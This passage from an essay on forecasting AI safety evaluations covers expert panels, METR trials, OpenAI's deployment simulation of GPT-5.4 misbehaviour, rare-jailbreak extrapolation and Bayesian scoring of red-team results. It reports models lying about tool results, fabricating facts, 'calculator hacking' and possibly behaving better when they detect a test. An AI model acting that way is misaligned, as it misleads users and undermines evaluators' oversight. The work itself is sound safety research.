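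Becker and colleagues gave the outside experts details of the trial's design and offered up to $50 for accuracy. The experts predicted a ratio, the time that tasks take without AI divided by the time they take with it, and the payment fell with the square of the error. A forecast of 39% less time is a ratio of 1.64, while the measured ratio was 0.84. It would have earned

$50 × (1 − (1.64 − 0.84)²) = $18.

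A forecast of no effect would have earned almost $49. The payment rule gives people a reason to state their average expectation honestly, much as the Brier score does for a probability. But each expert gave only one number, so readers can't tell whether the experts considered a slowdown impossible or fairly likely.

The developers' estimate after the work stayed close to their forecast, whereas hindsight bias would have moved it toward the true result. Their experience of doing the work barely corrected it. If METR had interviewed them without timing their work, it would have concluded that AI made these programmers about a fifth faster. The specialists who rated how much Claude Mythos 5.1 helped them were also judging from experience, so their ratings could contain a similar error.

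In the Active Site trial, participants with language models became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models fell short of what people needed. So using a model doesn't always make people overrate it, and an interviewer can't correct everyone's testimony by the same amount.

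A forecast also needs a measurable outcome, and METR's follow-up shows that this can be hard to get. Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that the original developers had taken 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero effect, and METR considers the data unreliable for other reasons too.

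The main problem is that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped these developers up more than the raw figures suggest, but calls the data only very weak evidence of how much.

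If an expert had predicted in August 2025 that the newer tools would save 30% of developers' time, the follow-up couldn't show whether she was right. Scoring her against the raw 4% would penalize her because the people and tasks that AI helped most had dropped out. Anyone writing a forecasting question about such a trial should therefore state when the question becomes void, perhaps if more than a stated share of participants withdraw or hold back tasks.

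### Panels that forecast many results

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gives forecasters many chances to be right, rather than the one chance they get in a single trial. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters every month since the summer of 2025. Few of the questions have reached their resolution dates, but actual developments have already surpassed some of the forecasts.

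In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after that survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, so the correct answer for 2026 will be at least 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented on the article that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The 14% forecast amounted to about two problems, so GPT-5.2 beat it by only about three.

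Panellists also predicted METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software task a model can complete by how long the task would take a human expert. At an 80% success rate, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) records. The survey closed on 11 May, so anyone who answered in its last three days could have seen that most of the progress expected for the year had already happened. These late answers belong in a separate group.

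One panellist, Todd (2026), scored his own forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He thinks almost everyone underestimated progress, superforecasters and the public most of all. He is candid about his errors, but he chose which other people's forecasts to review after he knew the outcomes, which makes his review weaker evidence than one based on questions fixed beforehand.

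AI Digest published a list of forecasting questions for 2025. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts of 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers, with the best benchmark scores at the end of the year.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
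| Cybench | Hacking puzzles | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

(A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a baseline set by human experts.) These forecasts are much better than the biorisk panel's forecast for the virology test. They covered only one year, and the survey showed people recent scores to extrapolate from. The organisers updated those scores several weeks into the survey, when o3 had raised the record on SWE-Bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%, but some people had already reasoned from the older figure.

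The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. These ratings are closer to a safety evaluation than most benchmarks are. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% that the autonomy rating would do the same, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three happened. The Brier scores for these medians are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, became void when OpenAI dropped the category. Forecasters had to predict the company's decisions as well as what its models could do, and Epoch AI notes that some expected OpenAI to avoid reporting higher risks.

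### Errors in both directions

Experts mostly underestimated benchmark scores, but they overestimated how much models would help beginners in a laboratory and experienced programmers. These results therefore don't support a simple rule that experts expect too much or too little from AI. The pattern could reflect a real difference between what models can do in a test and what people can do with them, but the evidence of overestimation comes from only two trials, both with models from the first half or middle of 2025.

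Most forecasters in this period underestimated AI progress, but *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid development with many numerical predictions, overestimated it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and later revised the figure to about 75%.

No one kind of forecaster always does best. Superforecasters came closest in the Active Site survey but did worse than experts on AI questions in a tournament that began in 2022. By 2025, the tournament's predictions could be scored for three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI had reached gold-medal level. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The two groups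 were about equally accurate across all 38 settled questions, which included some on climate and weapons.

Superforecasters may tend to expect smaller changes than experts do. That would make them more accurate when a new technology disappoints and less accurate when it doesn't, even if they understand AI no better or worse than the experts. They don't always expect slower progress, though. LEAP's superforecasters expected models to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while its experts didn't expect this until 2030. Organisers who can afford to recruit both groups should do so. In the 2022 tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

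The number of forecasters makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 77 people in the Active Site survey were all forecasting the same two success rates, so the survey gives only one example of experts being surprised. If some feature of the trial made the tasks unexpectedly hard, everybody was wrong for the same reason. Recruiting another 500 forecasters would have measured expert opinion more precisely, but only more trials could show how often experts are right. This trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to the essay for METR.

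Surprising cases are also more likely to reach the public. Becker and colleagues introduced their main result with the word "surprisingly", and the emergent misalignment survey became well known because researchers had not expected its findings. Suppose, in an invented example, that forecasters are roughly right about 80 of 100 evaluations. If researchers publish the forecasts for all 20 surprises but for only 20 of the other 80, half of the published cases will show experts being wrong. An organisation promoting advance forecasting would also have reason to choose striking examples.

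Evidence from social science suggests that selective publication does not fully explain why forecasters overestimated treatment effects in the Active Site and METR trials. DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed all 100 projects on their platform over four years, 66 of which had results, so they couldn't pick the surprising ones. Forecasters still overestimated effects on average. But the average forecast was also quite a good guide to the actual effect, so forecasts can be useful even when they are too high. If a panel predicted the effects of 20 AI tools, it might rank them fairly well while overestimating most of them, and an analyst with enough past results could correct for this.

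AI safety doesn't yet have enough past results for that. LEAP and the AI Digest survey are collecting them for benchmarks, where new scores come out every few weeks. But none of the forecasts described here was about how often attackers would get past a safeguard, so they give little indication of how well a panel would predict the outcome of the 200 attempts.

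## Advance forecasts by statistical methods and by AI models

A developer can also forecast how a new model will behave without asking anyone's opinion. OpenAI does this by having the model answer old conversations and counting how often it misbehaves, a method it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested the method on GPT-5 series models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Because this method doesn't need experts, a panel of experts ought to be able to forecast more accurately than it does.

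### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated auditor searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the team was not yet tracking.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, the team fixes the instructions for an AI grader, which then measures how often it occurs in the replies. That rate is the forecast.
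5. After release, the same grader measures the rate in real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the two.

GPT-5.2 lied about tools, for example by inventing the result of a search, in 65 of every 100,000 replies. When GPT-5.4 answered old GPT-5.2 conversations, the rate was 198 per 100,000, close to the 207 measured after its release. A forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie at the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have been too low by a factor of about three.

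The old conversations also make it hard for the model to recognise the exercise as a test, which matters because a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to tell tests from real use, classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost all the items in traditional evaluations.

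The forecasts cover only some uses of the models. The conversations come from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, and they exclude business accounts, OpenAI's programming tool Codex and anything with an attached file.

### The GPT-5.4 forecasts

Williams and colleagues used a simulation to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, then checked the forecasts against about 700,000 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026. They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The first was to assume that each rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. The second was to use Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI evaluation that covers nine of the 20 kinds and is made of conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved.

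The simulation did best at predicting whether misbehaviour would become more or less common. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 comparable cases (92%), against seven (54%) for Challenging Prompts. But those cases come from three releases, and the team made its forecasts for two of them after release. For GPT-5.4, the only one forecast in advance, the simulation got all four cases right and Challenging Prompts got two. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where it recorded no failures by any model and so could not predict a change. Excluding extremism, the simulation got nine of ten cases right and Challenging Prompts got seven.

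It was less successful at predicting the rates themselves. The table gives five of the 20, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

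In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The forecast of how often this would happen was 21 times too low, and using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been much closer.

The simulation was more accurate than "same rate as last time" for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. The score, a proper scoring rule, measures how surprising the observed counts would be if the forecast were right, and common kinds of misbehaviour affect it most. Excluding fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average score.

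Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat a forecast of no change for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a forecast of no change is wrong by at least that factor for all 11. The simulation did better for only three of the other nine kinds, and nobody knows before release which group a kind will fall into.

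To find the source of the errors, the team had GPT-5.4 answer its own real conversations in the simulation. A perfect simulation would have produced the same rates as ChatGPT, but the rates often differed. Without this mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the mismatch arose mainly because it ran the model with different software from ChatGPT's, and says it has since fixed this. It reached that diagnosis after seeing which forecasts had failed, so forecasts for later models will be a better test of the fix.

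The team also registered a forecast that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. A new kind occurring at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten such kinds, the chance that any of them appeared fewer than ten times would be at most 5%. The audit found no new kinds of misbehaviour.

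This reasoning assumes that the audit catches everything that appears at least ten times. The main evidence is that the audit could find calculator hacking in simulated GPT-5.1 replies. But the team already knew about calculator hacking, which was unusually common in that model, so this was an easy test.

### Three versions of one forecast

The team filed its first forecasts in a public registry on 6 March. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. It says that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two errors. An appendix by Williams and colleagues gives the results for each version.

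| Version | Compared with GPT-5.2's rates (20 kinds) | Compared with Challenging Prompts (9 kinds) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Better in 11, p = 0.64 | Better in 7, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April | Better in 12, p = 0.20 | Better in 8, p = 0.006 |
| Corrected | Better in 11, p = 0.66 | Better in 6, p = 0.047 |

Each p-value is the probability that chance would produce an advantage at least this large if neither method were better. For each of the nine kinds, the two methods' scores can be swapped or left as they are, which gives 512 possible arrangements. In the April version, only three of these favour the simulation at least as strongly as the real scores do, so the p-value is 3/512, or 0.006. After the corrections, 24 do, and the p-value is 0.047.

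Williams and colleagues describe the March filing as before the release. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March, and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*, reported the launch that afternoon. The discrepancy matters little for the test, because the March forecasts came before the conversations used to check them, which began on 12 March, whether or not the model was already public.

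Of the three versions, the March one gives the best idea of what OpenAI could have predicted at launch. It did not convincingly beat either simpler method, and its results can't show how well the improved simulation works.

The April forecasts were outcome-blinded, but the conversations had ended on 26 March and were already in OpenAI's records, so readers have to trust the team's statement that it hadn't inspected the outcomes. The registry's time stamp proves only when the team filed the forecasts. GPT-5.4 had also been in public use for over six weeks, so team members could have heard how it was behaving without opening the data. If readers accept the statement, the April version is a fair test of the improved simulation, but it can't show that OpenAI had such accurate forecasts when it decided to release the model.

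One of the two errors was in the calculations for Challenging Prompts, and fixing it improved that competing method's results. The other was a copying mistake in which the team entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made "same rate as last time" look like a very inaccurate forecast. The copying mistake accounts for nearly all of the difference between the April and corrected versions of the first comparison.

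Both corrections made OpenAI's own method look worse, so wishful thinking probably doesn't explain them. Still, people who know the outcomes may check some surprising numbers more carefully than others, and outsiders can't repeat the calculation without the private conversations. The corrected version is the best guide to the simulation's accuracy, but it is not a registered test. Williams and colleagues agree and say the p-value of 0.047 should not count as confirmation.

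The system card also contains forecasts with known dates. OpenAI estimated from its simulation before release that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with its harassment policy, which implies about 47 violations per 100,000. The team later measured 63.4 per 100,000, and its final forecast was 36.5. The earlier forecast was closer, so the improvements did not make every forecast more accurate, although the two forecasts may not have used identical procedures.

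### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

OpenAI says its simulation can't measure misbehaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A model with hundreds of millions of users could still produce many such failures every day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict these rare failures from near misses in a small test.

Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each query, even if the model nearly always refuses. A test usually records only whether the model gave a harmful answer. Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. As the number of queries grows, the highest probability among them tends to rise in a regular way, and they extend that trend to predict the highest probability in a much larger set.

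In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 queries. The tenth most dangerous gets a harmful answer once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the most dangerous once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). With the minus sign left off, the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, between the top 1% of queries and the top 0.1%. The method assumes that it keeps falling by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

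10,000 queries: 4 × 2/3 ≈ 2.67, so the worst query succeeds about 0.2% of the time

100,000 queries: 2.67 × 2/3 ≈ 1.78, so the worst query succeeds about 1.7% of the time.

If the developer had tried each of the 1,000 queries once, it would almost certainly have seen no failures at all. (The real method fits its line through the ten highest probabilities instead of just two.)

Jones and colleagues tested their statistical method on requests for instructions to make ten chemicals and nine biological substances, using 100,000 AI-written queries for each substance. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to help spot a danger, but with an error of up to a factor of ten, the true value behind a 1% forecast could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Over a wider range of sample sizes, their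 forecasts for the worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can falsely reassure a developer.

The average error in those tests was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Attackers who learn from each refusal and users with a new jailbreak violate that assumption.

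### Forecasting misbehaviour before training

Both methods need a finished model, or at least a late snapshot. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to predict misbehaviour from the training data, before anyone trains the model on it. They wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether further training of a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase one kind of misbehaviour, such as deception or flattery. The questions covered 17 models and 32 datasets, and the researchers found the answers by training the models.

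Leading AI models did badly when simply asked for the probability that misbehaviour would increase. Chen and colleagues measured how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where misbehaviour increased than to one where it did not. These models scored between 48% and 65%, and guessing would score 50%.

A more structured method scored 80%. An AI auditor reads the dataset and rates how consistently it encourages the misbehaviour in question and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour in general. A simple formula combines these ratings with how often that misbehaviour had increased in earlier experiments and how prone the model already was to it. The formula's Brier score was 0.134 on datasets it had not seen and on models stronger than those it had learned from. Always forecasting 22%, the approximate share of test cases that showed an increase, would have scored about 0.17.

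This method is meant to anticipate surprises like the emergent misalignment result described earlier. The formula relies mainly on the breadth rating, which reflects what researchers learned from that result. The method also makes timing simpler, because a forecast written before training is prospective even for the developer's own staff. But Chen and colleagues measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. When they used the ratings to remove suspect training examples, models usually chose fewer bad answers, though it was unclear whether they behaved better in open conversation.

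### AI models as forecasters

AI models have done better at forecasting ordinary benchmark scores. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 written descriptions of experiments, without the benchmarks' names or any results, and asked it to predict the score out of 100. They also gave 140 of these tasks to six graduate students and a professor, all specialists in the field. The specialists' average error was 19.6 points, and GPT-5's was 13.6. Guessing the average score every time would have given an error of 21.7, only slightly worse than the specialists'.

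This result doesn't show that GPT-5 would beat an expert panel. The specialists each worked alone, and Park and colleagues scored their individual answers instead of a group average. Averaging seven people's forecasts for the same task would probably have reduced their error. The forecasts were also single numbers with no indication of confidence, as in METR's developer trial.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had five leading AI models forecast the effects of changes meant to improve or worsen a machine-learning program. Each model saw the program, its current score and the proposed change. The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction of the effect right for 82% of the 269 proposed changes. Its R-squared was 0.49, meaning its predictions and the outcomes shared about half of their variation.

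Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimated large changes. When an idea changed a score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. But this looks only at ideas that turned out to have large effects, and any imperfect forecaster will seem too cautious about those. Before an experiment, a user has only the prediction and wants to know how large the change will be. The published figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one standard deviation, the real change averaged about

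0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.8,

where 0.61 is the slope of its predictions against the outcomes. A user should therefore reduce its forecasts slightly instead of increasing them.

The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition, part of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2026, scores entrants' forecasts before and after they see early results. Entrants give the probability that an AI system will answer each question in an unfamiliar benchmark correctly. They see up to 31 of the system's graded answers, one at a time, and receive Brier scores for forecasts made after 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 answers.

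Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, describe an entry that starts by asking Opus 5.5 how accurate the named system will be. It treats the estimate as a prior worth four answers, much like a beta distribution with a + b = 4. If the starting estimate is 70% and the system then gets three of seven questions right, the new estimate is

(3 + 4 × 0.7) / (7 + 4) ≈ 53%.

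In trial runs on hidden benchmarks, this method had a Brier score of 0.199 before the first answer, compared with 0.250 for always forecasting 50%. In simulations, the starting estimate made hardly any difference after about seven answers. An AI model's opinion is therefore most useful when a test is expensive and will produce only a few results.

Shan and colleagues also found that Opus 5.5 could predict much of the difference between AI systems on benchmarks older than its training data. On eight newer benchmarks, its rankings were little better than assuming that the most recently released system would score highest. The newer systems may be harder to rank, but some of its success on the older benchmarks may also have come from memorized published results.

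### How backtests leak answers

Waiting for new results takes months, so researchers often test AI forecasters on past events. In such a *backtest*, the model is supposed to use only information that was available on some earlier date. If it has access to later information, its forecast is retrospective, even if the researcher calls it an advance forecast. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe several ways this can happen in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*.

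The model may have learned the answer in training. Developers state a date at which a model's knowledge ends, but these dates are unreliable. A version of GPT-4o with a stated limit of October 2023 gave the correct date of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that November, once the researchers had told it that its limit was later. (It may have guessed, because people were already discussing the meeting in October.)

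Search engines can also leak information from after the forecast date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only after the pandemic began. Even if the pages were old, the search engine ranked them using later knowledge. The leak was more direct in Park and colleagues' study, where GPT-5's built-in web search made it possible to identify the source papers for roughly 70% of the results the model was meant to predict. The researchers replaced it with a search tool that excluded those papers.

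Even the choice of question can reveal the answer. Suppose a researcher in 2025 tests a forecasting method on an old question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the researcher can already know the answer only if it is no. A 2026 backtest has the same flaw if it includes the question of whether any model will pass a certain virology test by 2030, because the answer can be known in 2026 only if some model has already passed.

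Researchers who write questions from old news can also make them suspiciously specific. Paleka and colleagues quote one that nobody would have asked beforehand, about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

An expert who has seen a result can no longer give an outcome-blinded forecast of it, but a researcher can still get one from an AI model released before the result existed. Without web access or updated instructions, the model has no information about the result. The researcher does know the result, however, and could try different wordings until the model produces a convenient answer. Fixing the wording in advance, or using the same wording for many evaluations, would prevent this.

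To avoid leakage, Park and colleagues had GPT-5 predict 79 results from papers that had just appeared, before search engines could index them, and discarded any forecast for which the model had found the paper. Its average error was 14.0 points, about the same as in the backtest, which suggests that leakage did not explain most of its accuracy in the backtest.

### What experts can add

Statistical forecasts give experts a starting point, and experts can judge how far to trust it. OpenAI's simulation produces a single rate for each kind of misbehaviour, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 over 60 forecasts. If the errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90% of them would be smaller than a factor of 2.7, and an error as large as a factor of 21 would occur about once in 2.5 million forecasts, but one of the 60 had an error that large. A sensible range therefore has to allow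 for the simulation failing completely on some kinds of misbehaviour. An expert who knew that the simulation ran on different software, and that calculator hacking depends on how a model uses its browser, had a reason to give the calculator hacking forecast a much wider range than the others.

Experts can also consider changes that old conversations don't reflect. If a new model can send emails or control a computer, people will use it for tasks that nobody gave its predecessor. Engineers may know that the developer plans to add a filter a week after launch. Security specialists may know that attackers have started sharing a new technique that wouldn't appear in old conversations or a fixed set of test queries.

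For the red team's 200 attempts, the obvious baseline is the same attacker's success rate against the previous model. OpenAI's simulation is less suitable because it uses ordinary conversations, in which few people are trying to break the safeguards. If the attacker succeeded in 8% of attempts last time and the panel members expect 3%, they should be able to say what has changed. An AI model could supply another forecast, but the organiser should record it separately so that readers can compare its accuracy with the panel's.

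Outside panels can produce some of these baselines themselves, without access to OpenAI's records. Williams and colleagues also ran their simulation on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when the simulation used OpenAI's own recent conversations. In a modest 64% of comparisons, the WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often.

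These studies mostly compare methods with each other or with people working unaided, so it is unclear how much experts would improve a statistical forecast. An organiser could test this by collecting the panel's private estimates, showing them the statistical forecast, and then asking for final estimates. The forecast might anchor the experts, moving their answers toward it without making them more accurate. If that kept happening over several releases, the organiser could use the statistical forecast alone for those questions and save the panel's time for new tools, new attackers and failures too rare to appear in any sample.

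## Using the forecasts once the results are known

In the imaginary record of the 200 attempts, the graders lock the results on 20 March. Suppose the red team succeeded in 12 attempts (6%). Member A, the security researcher who froze a forecast of Beta(1, 49), had expected about four successes.

### The completed update

The analyst adds the model's 12 failures and the 188 attempts it withstood to A's prior:

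Beta(1 + 12, 49 + 188) = Beta(13, 237), with a mean of 13/250 = 5.2%.

To turn this into a release decision, the developer needs a rule fixed before the test. The FDA draft guidance describes a suitable form of rule for drug trials, in which the company names a minimum effect and a minimum probability in advance, and the trial succeeds if the posterior probability that the effect exceeds its minimum is high enough. The developer's rule might be to release the model only if there is at least a 90% chance that its failure probability is below 5%. A's prior alone put that chance at 92%, so the model would have passed before the test, but it clearly fails once the results are included.

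| What the analyst does | Posterior | Mean | Chance that the rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates A's frozen prior once | Beta(13, 237) | 5.2% | 52% |
| Counts the result twice | Beta(25, 425) | 5.6% | 68% |
| Ignores A and starts from a flat prior | Beta(13, 189) | 6.4% | 79% |

In the middle row, the analyst mistakes A's posterior for her prior. In the earlier example of double counting, this error led a developer to release a model it should have held back. Here it makes the model look worse, because the observed 6% is above the limit instead of below it.

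The developer holds the model back in all three cases, but the double-counting error can still affect later release decisions. Suppose the developer orders another 200 attempts on the unchanged model. It could release the model after four or fewer successes if it started from the correct posterior, but only after zero successes if it started from the double-counted one. If the true success rate were 3%, the model would meet the four-success limit 28% of the time and the zero-success limit about 0.2% of the time.

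The gap between 52% and 79% comes entirely from A's prior. The FDA is willing to take a posterior probability at face value when the prior accurately summarises what people knew before the trial. The developer should therefore ask whether A's forecast was reasonable before relying on the 52% figure.

### Whether the result conflicts with the forecast

A's 90% range for the failure probability ended at 5.9%, and the red team succeeded in 6.0% of its attempts. Her range could still be right, because the observed rate depends partly on luck, and a true rate of 5% could easily produce 12 successes. The analyst has to compare the count with A's prior predictive distribution, which allows for luck.

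The statistician George Box proposed a general check of this kind in 1980. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) describes how Evans and Moshonov adapted it to test the prior specifically. They use only the part of the data that bears on the unknown rate, here the number of successes, and add up the probabilities of all results that the prior made no more likely than the observed one. Under Beta(1, 49), each count is less likely than the one before it, so the total is the probability of 12 or more successes. This is 6.7%, about the same as the chance of four heads in a row with a fair coin.

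*bayprior* (Penn, 2026) describes software that runs such checks for clinical trials, and its worked example sets the threshold for conflict at 5% in advance. With that threshold, A's forecast would conflict with 14 or more successes, but not with 12. By default, the software treats the prior and the data as bell curves, which for A's forecast gives 12% instead of 6.7% and would flag a conflict at 15 successes instead of 14. The exact option, which Penn provides for beta priors, is the better choice. The software also reports four other measures of conflict, but Penn warns that all five depend on the same distance between prior and data, so a conflict on all of them is no stronger evidence than a conflict on one.

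Even a sound forecast will sometimes trigger a false alarm. If A's prior is right, the chance of 14 or more successes is 4.2%. A forecaster with the same chance of a false alarm on each of 20 unrelated questions would have a 58% chance of at least one.

The check is informative only if the forecaster had not seen the result. If A had copied her prior from the report, the probability of 12 or more successes under that prior would have been over a third, and she would have passed. A forecaster with no opinion, expressed as a uniform prior, also passes. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) points out that a uniform prior can never conflict with the data, since it makes every result equally likely.

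### What to do about a conflict

Member E, who had attacked the developer's previous model, froze a forecast of Beta(30, 170), which has a mean of 15%. That prior gives only a 0.2% chance of 12 or fewer successes, so someone has to find out why his forecast was so far off.

*Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (Nott, Seah and colleagues, 2019) advises checking the statistical model of the data before blaming the prior. If no failure rate could plausibly have produced the data, a different prior won't help. Suppose 11 of the 12 successes came in the last 50 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 11 or more would fall in the last quarter of the test about once in a million tests. The analyst should then ask whether someone changed a filter partway through, or whether the attack program, contrary to the plan, was learning between attempts.

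If the test holds up, the organiser should look at how E reached his forecast. Nott and colleagues give the example of a prior based on an earlier experiment. The prior conflicts with the new data, and an investigation finds that the earlier results were misreported. They argue that a new prior based on the corrected figures is legitimate, even though the conflict prompted the investigation. The same would be true if the panel's evidence file had given the wrong success rate for the previous model. But if E only says that 15% now looks too high to him, he is describing his posterior, and the analyst can't use it as a replacement prior.

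Nott and colleagues add that a conflict is worth investigating even when there is so much data that the prior hardly matters, because it reveals a problem with the elicitation. E may have imagined skilled people attacking the model when the question specified one attack program. Other members may have made the same mistake, even though their forecasts were not as far off.

Often nobody will find a cause. The analyst then needs a rule for relying less on the prior, and the plan should specify it before the test. An analyst who chose from the many available rules after seeing the results could probably find one that gave the answer the developer wanted. The review *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (2026) cites 27 works on mixture priors alone.

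One rule, which Nott and colleagues credit to Evans and Jang, is to list progressively weaker priors in advance and use the first one that doesn't conflict with the results. E's next prior might keep the average of 15% but have the weight of 20 attempts instead of 200. Under that prior, 12 or fewer successes would have a 13% chance, and his updated estimate would be 6.8% instead of 10.5%.

A *robust mixture prior* makes a similar adjustment automatically. The plan might give 80% of the weight to the expert's curve and 20% to a flat one. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) interprets a 20% weight as allowing for a 20% chance of prior-data conflict. Bayes' rule then shifts weight towards whichever curve better predicted the result. After 12 successes, the flat curve's weight falls to 8% for A but rises to 52% for E, whose estimate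 becomes 8.4%.

The flat curve competes poorly with A's because it spreads its probability over every count from 0 to 200. If the plan had used Beta(1, 9), with an average of 10%, the vague curve's share would have risen to 32% for A and 85% for E. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) recommends choosing the weight and the width together. It argues that, for the same confidence in the prior, the informative curve should get a smaller weight when the vague one is wide. An organiser can test a proposed mixture before the red team starts by calculating what it would give for 0, 12 and 40 successes.

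Other rules set the weights from the data. *WOW* (2025) describes some that reduce the prior's influence when the gap between old and new data exceeds a preset threshold, or when the probability from a conflict check falls below one. It also gives an example in which such rules still relied too heavily on a conflicting prior, so specifying a rule in advance doesn't guarantee it will work well.

### Scoring the panel

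The *logarithmic score* is a proper scoring rule that uses the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so the analyst can rank the panel by the probability each member's prior gave to exactly 12 successes. The last column shows how the members would have done if the red team had succeeded only three times.

| Member | Final prior | Probability of 12 successes | Probability of 3 successes |
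|---|---|---|---|
| A, security researcher | Beta(1, 49) | 1.4% | 10.3% |
| B, superforecaster | Beta(2, 78) | 1.9% | 11.9% |
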